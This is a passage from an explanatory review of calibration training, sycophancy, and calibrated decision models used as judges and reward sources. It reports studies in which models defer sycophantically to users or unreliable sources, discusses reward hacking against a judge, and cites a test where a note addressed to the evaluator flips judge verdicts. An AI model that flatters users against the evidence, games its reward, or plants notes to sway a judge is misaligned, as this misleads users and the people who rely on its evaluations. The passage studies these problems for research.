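Training with the 0-or-1 reward, which favours the most common choice, made the predictions worse than before, and training with the proper score made them better. Jev did worse than the untrained Qwen model on all three, although it did better than Qwen on two collections of questions about images. Jev had no training on these collections, so its results show only that its ordinary probabilities are a poor guide to how opinion divides in these surveys.

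BGPO's lists of beliefs are less certain than its predictions, because different lists can produce the same overall split. In a test where each simulated person followed one of four known rules, BGPO grouped people almost perfectly. But with real viewers of a landscape painting, it estimated that 37 per cent held a belief associated with sadness, though no annotator had chosen that emotion.

Correcting a model's overall confidence isn't enough to reveal disagreement among annotators either. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) covers 9,553 online comments that five people had each rated for severity as cyberbullying. When the annotators disagreed about a comment, a model corrected with temperature scaling still put most of its probability on one severity level, while a model trained on all five ratings spread its probability across levels in line with their ratings.

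These methods give a fuller account of what people think, but on a factual question that still isn't the same as the truth. If 60 per cent of annotators share a misconception, BGPO might represent both views accurately, but it can't determine which is correct.

### Averages that hide opposite errors

Even with perfect labels, calibration across all questions can hide errors that cancel out. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found an example in a system that estimates whether a Qwen model's answers are right. On computer-security questions where it was 70 to 80 per cent confident, it looked well calibrated until they separated the answers by how the model had reasoned:

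| Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Reasoning considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Other reasoning | 76.4% | 90.6% |

The less accurate group must make up about 39 per cent of the answers, given these figures. A user who relied on the overall figure would trust those answers far too much and the rest too little.

In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) searched automatically for such groups in twelve language models on four benchmarks. Models were often overconfident in some groups and underconfident in others, though some erred mostly in one direction. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), which covers eight model families and more than 100 languages, reports that calibration differs systematically between English and other languages. A model could therefore pass a calibration test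 of mostly English questions and still mislead people who use it in Swahili.

The usual remedy is multicalibration, which requires a model's probabilities to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even when the groups overlap. A typical algorithm finds the group and confidence level with the largest error, corrects those probabilities, and repeats until every error is small. Fedorova and colleagues started with groups based on topic, then added groups based on the model's reasoning, which reduced the Brier score by a further 4.5 to 15 per cent on four benchmarks.

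The remedy would also solve the problem of calibration without knowledge if every distinct question formed its own group, because only the best possible predictor would then pass. In Murphy's terms, a model that misses differences between groups loses resolution. Telling the two groups of security answers apart would improve the Brier score by about 0.04, so a proper scoring rule already rewards a model for finding such groups on its own.

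Multicalibration needs enough labelled examples from each group to measure the model's error on it, and someone has to think of the group or find it in the data. Fedorova and colleagues also show that adding groups doesn't always improve predictions. Multicalibration can't correct biased labels. If annotators wrongly rate one dialect as more aggressive, a model calibrated for that dialect will reproduce their bias. For sycophancy, the groups to check are questions that include a user's opinion.

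### When conditions change

Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. The earlier model, which reports 0.9 or 0.1 depending on a clue, is calibrated when half of all cases are yes. The clue pointing to yes appears in 90 per cent of yes cases and 10 per cent of no cases. If the share of yes cases falls to a tenth, then among 1,000 new cases the clue appears in 90 of the 100 yes cases and 90 of the 900 no cases. The model still reports 0.9 for all 180, but only half of them are yes.

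The model and the clue are unchanged, and the model still separates likely cases from unlikely ones. A developer could correct its probabilities with a few hundred fresh labels. A more capable model might adjust without new labels. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather model that receives information that its wind gauge has jammed. If the model accurately represents how the readings are produced, it would ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

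A change in conditions often damages a model's calibration more than its knowledge. Until new labels arrive, the developer may not know that predictions made with 0.9 confidence are now right only half the time. Software that acts automatically above a confidence threshold would keep acting in the meantime.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A forecast can also influence the event it describes, so two very different forecasts of the same event can both be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a widely trusted model publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If it publishes 10 per cent, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing, but if it publishes 99 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99 per cent.

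A proper scoring rule gives a better score to the forecast that ruins the bank. The average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the calm forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the alarming one. The proof that honest reporting is best assumes that the report doesn't change the outcome. When the report does change it, a model can improve its score by making the outcome more predictable.

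Less dramatic versions of this could occur in ordinary software. Suppose a decision model sends a support ticket to the billing team, which handles it even though the technical team would have been a better choice. If the company's log then records "billing" as the correct team, the model's choice has produced the label that marks it as correct.

Fornasiere and colleagues propose to prevent this by making the training reward independent of a prediction's effects. Developers would ask the model only hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the published figure were 10 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that checking the answers accurately is an open problem, since only one figure is ever published.

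Developers can more simply avoid the incentive by training on events that have already happened, since a new forecast can't change them. Turtel and colleagues did this with old questions from Polymarket. The incentive returns if developers keep training a model on outcomes that its own published forecasts have influenced. Even if a model had no incentive to manipulate anyone, there would still be two calibrated figures it could publish for the bank.

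### Questions without an outcome

Some questions, such as whether a government should put liberty above equality, never get an outcome label because no event or test would settle them. A calibration reward can't score the answers, so a model's confidence on these questions has to carry over from other training.

Canavan and colleagues tested how that confidence behaves by mixing solutions to school mathematics problems with political statements about what ought to happen. Ideally, a model would be confident about the mathematics and give the political statements middling scores. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics, with 50 per cent meaning that scores varied equally on both. None of the methods that worked without correct labels for this task reached 60 per cent, although some were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These methods weren't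 calibration rewards, but the test shows that a method can do well on factual questions without being cautious about values.

A developer could train the model to report 0.5 on every value judgement, but giving it a separate option for questions without a factual answer would be clearer. With the first approach, 0.5 would mean "this has no factual answer" instead of "half of such statements are true", and somebody would have to decide which statements have no factual answer.

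Many value questions contain factual ones. There is no outcome label for whether a carbon tax is fair, but there can be one for whether it reduced emissions, so a calibration reward could make a model more accurate about the tax's consequences. A developer could also ask the model what share of people consider the tax fair. The answer is measurable, but training on it makes public opinion the target again.

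For matters of taste, human judgement is the right target. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a task in which the better poem is always the one that mentions the sun. The researchers designed this task to make their method fail, because a model can't infer this preference from what it has learned about good poetry and can learn it only from the person who holds it.

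## Does calibration training stop a model from following the user's opinion?

Calibration training does not by itself stop a model from following the user's opinion. A calibration reward does not reward agreement itself, so it removes the incentive to agree that ratings can create. But it does reward a model for treating the user's opinion as evidence, and how far the model should move toward that opinion depends on how often users are right. No published experiment appears to have measured sycophancy before and after training on a calibration reward, so this answer is based on algebra and on experiments with other rewards.

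### Why agreement stops paying

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 on a certain kind of two-option question, and A is right 70 per cent of the time. A user says the answer is B, but users are right only half the time on these questions, so the opinion carries no information.

In RLHF, moving towards B could raise the model's reward, because raters sometimes prefer agreement. Under the Brier score, moving from 0.7 to 0.5 raises its average penalty by (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 for each option, or 0.08 in total. Nothing offsets this increase, because the formula has no term for whether the user likes the answer.

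The reward therefore actively discourages sycophancy. A model that starts training with a habit of deferring to the user loses reward, on average, when it defers without good reason, so the updates weaken the habit. This only works if the training prompts include users' opinions.

### How far should the model move?

Users often know something, though. Suppose they are right 60 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct. Out of 1,000 of these questions, A is correct on 700, and users wrongly say B on 40 per cent of those, or 280. B is correct on the other 300, and users say so on 60 per cent of them, or 180. So users say B on 460 questions, and A is correct on 280 of these:

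280 / (280 + 180) ≈ 0.61

When a user says B, the model should therefore lower A from 0.7 to about 0.61. A model that stayed at 0.7 would be miscalibrated on these questions, and a proper scoring rule would push it down. The same calculation gives other answers for other users:

| How often users are right | A's probability after a user says B |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.61 |
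| 70% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.21 |

If users are right more than 70 per cent of the time, they are more reliable than the model, and it should switch to B. A test that counts every switch as sycophancy would penalise the model for doing so. If users are right less than half the time, their support for B is a reason to favour A.

In general, the user's opinion multiplies the odds of the user's answer by r/(1 − r), where r is the fraction of the time users are right. If r is 0.6, the factor is 1.5. In the earlier RLHF example, a 60 per cent preference among raters also multiplied the odds by 1.5 when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was strong, but by 58 when it was weak. With a proper scoring rule, the best factor remains 1.5 even when the developer trains harder.

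The calculation assumes that users' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If a user and the model both picked up the same myth from the same websites, the user's agreement adds little evidence. A developer doesn't have to work out in advance how much their mistakes overlap, because the scoring rule rewards whatever change in confidence fits the outcomes.

### Deference learned from the wrong users

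A model that learns the right amount of deference for one group of users can defer too much or too little to another. Suppose a developer trains it on opinions that are right 60 per cent of the time, then releases it to people who are right only half the time. When one of them says B, the model still lowers its probability for A from 0.7 to 0.61, although it should stay at 0.7. The model is now sycophantic, since it moves further than the evidence warrants, even though the labels were correct and the scoring rule was proper. Conversely, a model trained on careless users will defer too little to experts.

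Mixed groups of users cause a similar problem. Suppose half the users are experts who are right 90 per cent of the time and half are novices who are right 50 per cent of the time. A model that can't distinguish them does best by moving to 0.50 whenever anyone says B. This estimate is calibrated across all users, but the right figures are 0.21 for an expert and 0.70 for a novice. If the prompts contain clues to expertise, the scoring rule rewards the model for using them. The model may then defer to anyone who claims to be a doctor, unless its training data include enough people who make that claim and are wrong.

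### How overall calibration can hide sycophancy

Calibration figures usually pool all the questions in a test, which can hide deference. Suppose a model gives 1,000 claims a probability of 0.8, with these invented results:

| Claims given 0.8 | Number | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user endorses the claim | 500 | 350 | 70% |
| The user doesn't endorse it | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

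The pooled calibration error is zero, but the model is overconfident by 10 points when the user endorses a claim and underconfident by 10 points when the user doesn't. A model would produce this pattern if it raised its confidence in some claims from 0.7 to 0.8 because users endorsed them and lowered its confidence in others from 0.9 to 0.8 because users rejected them.

Splitting the results by the user's opinion shows whether the model gives that opinion too much or too little weight. If it gives too little, claims the user endorses will come true more often than the model predicted. If most test questions include no user opinion, even a large error on the rest will barely affect the overall result.

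A proper scoring rule rewards the model only slightly for fixing this. The squared error for these claims averages 0.16, and replacing 0.8 with 0.7 and 0.9 would lower it to 0.15. Training could easily fail to make such a small improvement while the model still has larger errors to correct.

### Small models and the dog's opinion

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) compared how much a suggested answer shifts a model's answer probabilities with the shift that Bayes' rule would warrant, in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*. They gave three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Some prompts added a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", and others credited the same suggestion to the user's friend or dog. The models reasoned before answering, and the team sampled 200 to 500 answers per prompt to measure the shifts.

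The shift was measured as the change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability a model gives to the suggested answer. An ideal reasoner responding to a source of known reliability would add a constant to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The models' average shift was nearly constant for suggested answers that started between 10 and 90 per cent, although it varied a lot between individual questions.

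The size of the shift was harder to justify. In the Qwen and Gemma models, a dog's suggestion raised the log-odds by at least 2 on average, which multiplies the odds by more than seven. An answer that started at 30 per cent would rise to about 76. One of Qwen's reasoning traces included the sentence "I must trust the Dog's intuition." On questions with four options, a shift of 2 would be warranted if the dog were right about 71 per cent of the time, because the warranted shift is ln(3r/(1 − r)), where r is the dog's accuracy.

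Telling the models how reliable the source was made little difference. On four-option questions, a source that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than chance, so its suggestion should have no effect, and a less accurate source should push the model away from its suggestion. Yet both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt put the source's accuracy at zero. As the stated accuracy rose from 5 to 95 per cent, the shift should have grown by 5.89, but Qwen's grew by 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40.

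The models could move away from an answer when the prompt said it was wrong. "The answer is not (X)" lowered the answer's log-odds by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But a suggestion attributed to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model still raised the suggested answer's log-odds by about 0.44, enough to increase a probability of 30 per cent to 40 per cent.

Calibration training can make a model easier to sway, as in the earlier example. With a pull of 2 in log-odds towards the user's opinion, a model that is 95 per cent confident in its answer drops to 72 per cent and keeps it, but a model that is 65 per cent confident drops to 20 per cent and switches.

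It is hard to predict whether calibration training would leave the influence of the user's opinion unchanged, because training on prompts with opinions can affect answers to prompts without them, and perhaps the reverse. Guo and colleagues trained a very small model on an artificial task and rewarded it for following hints. A worthless source of hints came to strongly influence the model's answers. Its answers to questions without hints changed too, although that stage of training included no such questions.

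### Larger models and better evidence

Leading models give more weight to a source's reliability. Shapira and colleagues' study of in-context updating tested two versions of GPT-5.6, along with Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on questions that each model had already answered correctly, this time adding a claim that supported a plausible wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When a user and a more trustworthy source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

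The researchers also checked whether the models were trying to please the user. In some runs they told the models that the user would see the answer, and in others that only a private grader would. The user's mistaken claim had a similar effect either way. If models defer even when the user won't see the answer, taking approval out of the reward may not be enough to stop them. They would also need training that penalises giving unsupported claims too much weight.

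Calibration training would have to avoid making models stubborn. In a further test, half the questions were ones the model had first answered wrongly, and each of these came with a suggestion of the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Sonnet 5. Opus's lower rate is not clear evidence of better judgement, because it adopted suggestions from a trustworthy source only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet. Instructions against sycophancy also made models less willing to follow trustworthy sources.

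Sycophancy and accepting correct suggestions from reliable sources depend partly on the same weights. In each of two open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources. When the team chose weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same.

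Calibration training has an advantage over these fixes because it rewards a model for accepting good corrections as well as for resisting bad ones. Nobody has yet shown that a model trained this way can tell good corrections from bad ones in practice.

Deference can also appear in the tone of an answer without changing its conclusion. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) used AI judges to estimate how strongly a user's message and a model's reply each supported a claim. A score of 20 means the model's expressed belief moves 20 per cent as far as the user's in log-odds. In conversation, leading models scored from about zero (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2). When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, Claude Fable 5 scored 19 and the highest score was 70.

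Zero is the right score only if the user's opinion gives the model no new information. Botas and colleagues tried to ensure this by choosing claims about the wider world, such as whether social media makes teenagers anxious, and by removing messages that contained new evidence. On questions about the user's own job or symptoms, a score of zero would mean the model was wrongly ignoring what the user knows.

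### What happens when users are sometimes right

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, asked Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao models 12,165 yes/no questions from real Chinese web searches. The models could answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". They were tested with both right and wrong user opinions, so the results show both the benefits and the harms of deferring to the user. Wrong opinions raised the rate of wrong answers by 1 to 12 percentage points for all three models, with or without reasoning.

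The largest increase was for Qwen with reasoning. The last two rows add an instruction not to go along with the user unless the claim is true:

| Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 61.3% | 29.3% | 9.5% |
| User is wrong | 56.1% | 41.4% | 2.5% |
| User is right | 71.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| User is wrong, with instruction | 63.3% | 33.5% | 3.2% |
| User is right, with instruction | 64.4% | 31.3% | 4.4% |

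If users were right 60 per cent of the time, their opinions would raise Qwen's correct answers from 61.3 to 65.0 per cent (0.6 × 71.0 + 0.4 × 56.1). Wrong answers would also rise, from 29.3 to 32.0 per cent, because the model would give definite answers to questions it had called uncertain. Opinions would reduce wrong answers only if users were right more than about 77 per cent of the time.

With the instruction, the user's opinion had almost no effect on Qwen's answers. Even for this one model and set of questions, whether that improves accuracy depends on how often users are right. The instruction would lower the share of correct answers from 65.0 to 64.0 per cent if users were right 60 per cent of the time, and raise it slightly if they were right half the time.

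The instruction often led the other two models to express uncertainty instead of answering. When Doubao answered without reasoning and the user was wrong, the instruction cut wrong answers from 21.6 to 12.3 per cent, but correct answers also fell, from 42.1 to 37.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues conclude that avoiding agreement with false beliefs isn't the same as preserving accuracy.

### Sycophancy without ratings

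The argument for calibration rewards would be strongest if sycophancy came mainly from human preference ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for its origin in three open model families whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, how often it sided with the user's opinions on politics and other subjects, and how much it flattered users who asked for personal advice.

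Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. After the models learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, is especially relevant because its training ended with RLVR:

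| Test | Original text | Imitation | Preferences | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Flatters in personal advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

The largest increase in agreement with users' opinions came during RLVR, which rewards verified answers. Removing human ratings from the reward therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will become less deferential. One model isn't enough to establish a pattern, however, and agreement in Tülu 3 rose by only 1.5 points at the same stage.

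Ratings may still have contributed indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that many of the example answers were written by larger commercial models that had been through preference training. The study also covers only small models, so it doesn't rule out a bigger role for ratings in products such as ChatGPT.

### The closest experiment

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) is the closest study to a direct test, though it uses a different reward from calibration training. The researchers trained SmolLM3-3B on 800 true/false questions, each with a statement of the user's opinion. They adapted the reward from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a 2004 method for encouraging honest survey answers when nobody knows the truth.

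For each question, the model produced 64 responses, each containing an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would answer "true". One part of the reward favoured answers that were more common among the 64 responses than predicted. For example, if 60 per cent of the responses were "true" and the typical prediction was 50 per cent, "true" scored ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 and "false" scored ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. The other part was a logarithmic score for the prediction.

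The team then asked 100 new questions with and without the opinion and counted how often the answer changed. Before training, it changed on about 23 per cent of them:

| Training | Answers that change | Gain in accuracy when the user gives an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian Truth Serum reward | 4% | 13 points |
| Prediction score only | 9% | 11 points |
| Reward for correct answers | 5% | 17 points |
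| Imitating correct answers | 1% | 22 points |

The prediction score is the part most like a calibration reward, because it is a proper scoring rule for a stated probability. But it scores that probability against the spread of the model's own answers, so it doesn't reward truth. Mytsyk and colleagues expected it to do little by itself and can't explain why it worked.

The third row is more informative about training on outcomes. An ordinary reward for correctness nearly eliminated the changes when every training prompt contained an opinion. A calibration reward with the same labels and prompts might do the same. But imitating correct answers worked at least as well and used about an eightieth of the compute that the full reward did, so reinforcement learning wasn't necessary here.

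The evidence is limited. The team trained each version once, and a single test question shifts the result by a full percentage point. With the same prompt, the full reward made Llama, Qwen and Gemma models change their answers slightly more often, although Qwen had started at only 10 per cent. The test also counts every change of answer as sycophancy, so it can't show whether the trained model still accepts a good correction.

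*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the reverse effect, whether training a model to be sycophantic harms its calibration. Qwen3-8B was rewarded for agreeing with planted wrong answers. Its calibration error rose by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a model could be sycophantic and still have a good overall calibration figure.

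### Does Jev follow opinions?

Jev has no conversation partner to please, but the text it judges can contain opinions. A customer might write "this is obviously a billing error" in a support ticket that belongs with the technical team. The customer's diagnosis is some evidence about the right team, and a calibrated Jev would weigh it according to how reliable such diagnoses are.

No published test appears to have measured whether calibration training stops a model from following the user's opinion. The 28 early papers that Tang and Zheng reviewed cover option names, misleading context and hidden instructions, but not a user's stated opinion. The bias experiments by Imperatrice and colleagues don't include user opinions either. *JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that one added sentence was enough to redirect 41.5 per cent of Jev's correct decisions to a chosen wrong answer, but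 it excluded sentences that told Jev which answer to pick.

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) uses Jev to detect sycophancy in other models. In one example, a user suggested Keanu Reeves as the answer to a question about the band Dogstar, and a model wrongly corrected this to Will Smith. The benchmark had labelled the reply sycophantic, but Jev put the probability of deference at 0.04, which seems right, since the model had contradicted the user.

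## Can the method train models that write free text?

Calibrated decisions can help train a model that writes free text, but only if something turns the text into a question with a checkable answer. Jev doesn't write text, so it can't flatter anyone in prose, and training it doesn't change any chatbot. RLCR does train models that write, but it scores only one answer and one confidence figure, while an ordinary chatbot reply may contain a dozen claims, some advice and an apology.

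Training one model to both make decisions and write text doesn't close this gap. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) fine-tuned small Qwen models to make Jev-style decisions and added a penalty to stop their general writing from getting worse. Such a penalty keeps the writing close to what it was before, so it would tend to preserve any flattery too. For the calibrated probability to change what a chatbot writes, it has to be part of the chatbot's own reward.

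### A decision model as the judge

A decision model could replace the reward model in RLHF and answer a factual question about each response instead of predicting what raters would choose. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested this on mathematics in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Their judge, a 26-billion-parameter decision model, reads a problem and a response without seeing the answer key, then gives a probability that the final answer is correct.

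The judge answers each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and the researchers average the two probabilities to cancel any preference for the option listed first. They then correct the average, p, with Platt scaling, which can shift probabilities up or down as well as make them more or less extreme:

reward = σ(1.036 × ln(p/(1 − p)) − 0.556)

The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability. A judgement of 80 per cent becomes a reward of 0.71, and one of 50 per cent becomes 0.36. The team fitted the two constants on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and kept them fixed during training. In tests on existing data, about a hundred labels were enough for nearly the best quality.

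Agnihotri and Kapoor used this reward to train Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 problems for 100 steps. They repeated the training with other rewards and left everything else the same. One comparison used the Qwen model underlying the judge, with the same question and the same corrections, but took the probabilities from its next-word predictions. These are the results on MATH500, a set of 500 problems kept out of training:

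| Reward | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 837 |
| Random | 72.8% | 863 |
| Ordinary language model as judge | 75.5% | 856 |
| Decision model as judge | 76.8% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 1,049 |

The random reward serves as a control because Qwen models have sometimes improved at mathematics even when the reward was meaningless. Here the random reward led to almost no improvement, so the judge's reward caused most of the gain. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 44.8 to 51.7 per cent. Rewards from a judge without the answers worked as well as rewards based on the answer key, give or take about 1.6 points.

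It is less clear whether calibration explains the result. The ordinary language model received the same correction, and its deficit of 1.3 points could be due to chance. Platt scaling also doesn't change which of two responses gets the higher reward, and the training algorithm works by comparing responses to the same problem. Training with the decision model's uncorrected probabilities would have isolated the effect of the correction, but the team didn't do this.

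This reward also doesn't teach the chatbot to express doubt. If the judge is perfectly calibrated, the average reward is the same as under a 0-or-1 reward, so the chatbot isn't penalized for sounding certain when it is wrong, unless the judge also answers a separate question about overconfidence.

### Reward hacking and hard problems

A model hacks its reward when it finds a way to score higher without doing the task better. To check for this, Agnihotri and Kapoor recorded whether each of the 25,600 responses in the training run was actually correct. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy for all 100 steps. It would have climbed above the true accuracy if the model had been hacking the reward. Responses became longer, but this also happened when the reward came from the answer key, so the extra length was probably not reward hacking.

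The judge's calibration error on these responses was 7.4 points, compared with 14.1 for the ordinary language model. This is encouraging because the judge's calibration data included none of this model's responses. But the model had only 1.7 billion parameters, a fifteenth of the judge's size, and trained for only 100 steps. A stronger chatbot trained for longer might exploit weaknesses in the judge that this one didn't.

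The judge did worse on hard problems. The researchers selected 1,758 that the untrained model solved at most three times in eight. When all eight attempts fail, an answer key gives every one of them zero, and the model has nothing to learn from. The judge can give partial credit by estimating where the first mistake occurs:

reward = r + (1 − r) × 0.5 × progress

Here r is the corrected probability that the answer is right, and progress is the expected share of steps before the first mistake. An attempt with r = 0.2 and progress of 0.6 gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.44.

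After 50 steps on these problems, the model trained with the judge alone scored 74.1 per cent on MATH500, and the one trained with the answer key scored 75.3. Using the answer key for right answers and the judge's partial credit for wrong ones gave 75.7. These differences could be due to chance, but the judge overestimated how many responses were right. It gave them an average probability of 28 per cent, when only 17 per cent were right. The constants came from an easier mix of problems and did not fit these.

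The judge was also overconfident outside mathematics. When its uncorrected probability that a computer program was correct was above 90 per cent, only 74 per cent of the programs were correct. Refitting the constants on 100 labelled programs cut the calibration error from 14.2 to 9.0 points. So a developer who wants to train on questions without an answer key still needs some answers to questions of the same kind and difficulty. The training experiment also had just one run per reward, all on mathematics, where an answer key was available.

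### Jev as the judge

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, used Jev itself to train two chatbots, with safety as the target. For harmful requests, the reward was 1 minus Jev's probability that the response would help to cause harm. For other requests, it was 1 minus the probability that the response was a refusal. The table gives two runs of each method. A "win" means that an AI judge preferred the trained model's response to the original's on everyday instructions:

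| Training | Llama: harmful requests that succeed | Llama: wins | Qwen: harmful requests that succeed | Qwen: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 50% | 24.0% | 50% |
| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 23%, 34% | 5.3%, 4.7% | 17%, 20% |
| Jev's probability, rounded to 0 or 1 | 16.3%, 16.7% | 28%, 34% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Jev's probability plus helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 59%, 53% | 2.7%, 11.7% | 44%, 47% |

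Jev can therefore change how a chatbot writes, for about two dollars in fees per run. But the safety reward alone made the chatbots much less helpful. The team fixed this by having Jev also score helpfulness on ordinary requests, which restored all of Llama's win rate and most of Qwen's. They had chosen the wording of the helpfulness question by testing it on pairs of responses with known preferences, so the reward again depended partly on preferences.

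Comparison with the rounded reward is a better test of what probabilities add, because both rewards use the same judge. With rounding, the model learned nothing from 92 per cent of harmful requests, because all eight sampled responses got the same reward. The figure was 70 to 75 per cent with probabilities.

When the model was trained with the probabilities, harm that Jev could detect fell faster than harm it missed. Total harm fell, but a larger share of what remained was harm that Jev confidently passed, and other AI judges often passed it too. A judge of truthfulness would probably have the same limitation. False claims that it rates as true would survive the training, and adding a second judge that makes similar errors might not help.

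### How good are decision models at judging?

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared 14 decision models with general language models as judges. On JudgeBench, which consists of pairs of responses where only one is correct, the decision models chose correctly between 67 and 85 per cent of the time. The table shows three of them. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts that flipped when Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator to the wrong response:

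| Judge | JudgeBench accuracy | With a reference answer | Calibration error (points) | Verdicts flipped by a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 91.4% | 1.9 | 23.3% |
| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 93.4% | 3.0 | 0.4% |
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 88.0% | 5.8 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | – | 7.5 | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | – | 3.8 | 1.1% |

Jev had the lowest calibration error of any judge and was about as accurate as GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Judges that could reason first scored about ten points higher. Most decision models caught up when GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference answer per question and the models only had to check whether a response agreed with it. For choosing the best of 16 responses, this cost a sixteenth as much as having GPT-5.6 reason about them all. However, any mistakes in the reference answers carry over into the reward.

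The notes are a concern for training because a chatbot that happened to write something similar would get a higher reward and learn to repeat it. Subramanian recommends testing for this weakness before using a decision model on text from a system that is optimising against it. Elaborate answers can also mislead decision models. Jev's accuracy was 12.9 points lower when the more elaborate response was the worse one than when it was the better one. For the other decision models, the gap was 15 to 33 points.

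Neither Lee and colleagues nor Subramanian tested whether the judges follow a user's opinion. A judge that reads the whole conversation could agree with the user and reward the chatbot for agreeing too. A developer could reduce this risk by removing the user's opinion from the judge's input and asking the judge only whether the chatbot's claims are true.

### Rewarding text that helps a reader to forecast

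A judge of correctness doesn't reward well-placed doubt. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, developed a method that does. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can then make calibrated forecasts about related questions. The reader never rates the text. Training works like this:

1. Take a trivia question with a known answer, and turn it into a request for a paragraph on the subject.
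2. Have the model write the paragraph.
3. Have a reader use the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers.
4. Reward the model with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

If the paragraph leads the reader to put 60 per cent on the right answer, the reward is ln 0.6 = −0.51. If it confidently favours a wrong answer and the reader puts only 1 per cent on the right one, the reward is −4.6. The log score is proper, so the model's expected reward is highest when its text conveys the probabilities that the evidence supports.

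Band and colleagues trained small models to imitate human readers and used them in place of people. Before reinforcement learning began, they also needed a chatbot that already expressed some doubt. They had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on each subject and used Claude 2 to merge them into one, with confidence based on how often each claim appeared. If 90 per cent of the paragraphs made the same claim, the merged version would sound nearly certain about it. They then trained Llama to imitate the merged paragraphs.

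The finished model was at least as accurate as a version trained with a reward for correct facts, and much better calibrated. This held for both human and simulated readers, although the team had told both to ignore what they already knew. It also held for science questions and biographies, which the training hadn't included.

In one biography, of the Formula 1 car designer Rory Byrne, the model trained on correct facts wrote flatly that Byrne had joined the Williams team in 1981. The calibrated model gave a 50 per cent chance that he had designed cars for teams such as Williams, Benetton and Lotus. It also wrote that it was unsure whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. He was born in South Africa, so the doubt was justified but both suggestions were wrong.

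In principle, this reward is well suited to reducing sycophancy. If the text agrees with a user's false belief, the user's forecast stays wrong and the reward is low, even if the user enjoyed reading it. But the readers in this experiment had no beliefs of their own for the text to agree with. Training against sycophancy would require readers who start with an opinion and requests that mention it.

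Later work still rewards a text for how it informs a reader, but does not always score the reader's probabilities. *From General to Targeted Rewards* (2025) rewards a long text by the share of related questions that a language model can answer correctly after reading it. Each answer scores 1 or 0, so a hesitant text and an overconfident one get the same reward if they lead the reader to the same answers.

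### Rating advice after its consequences

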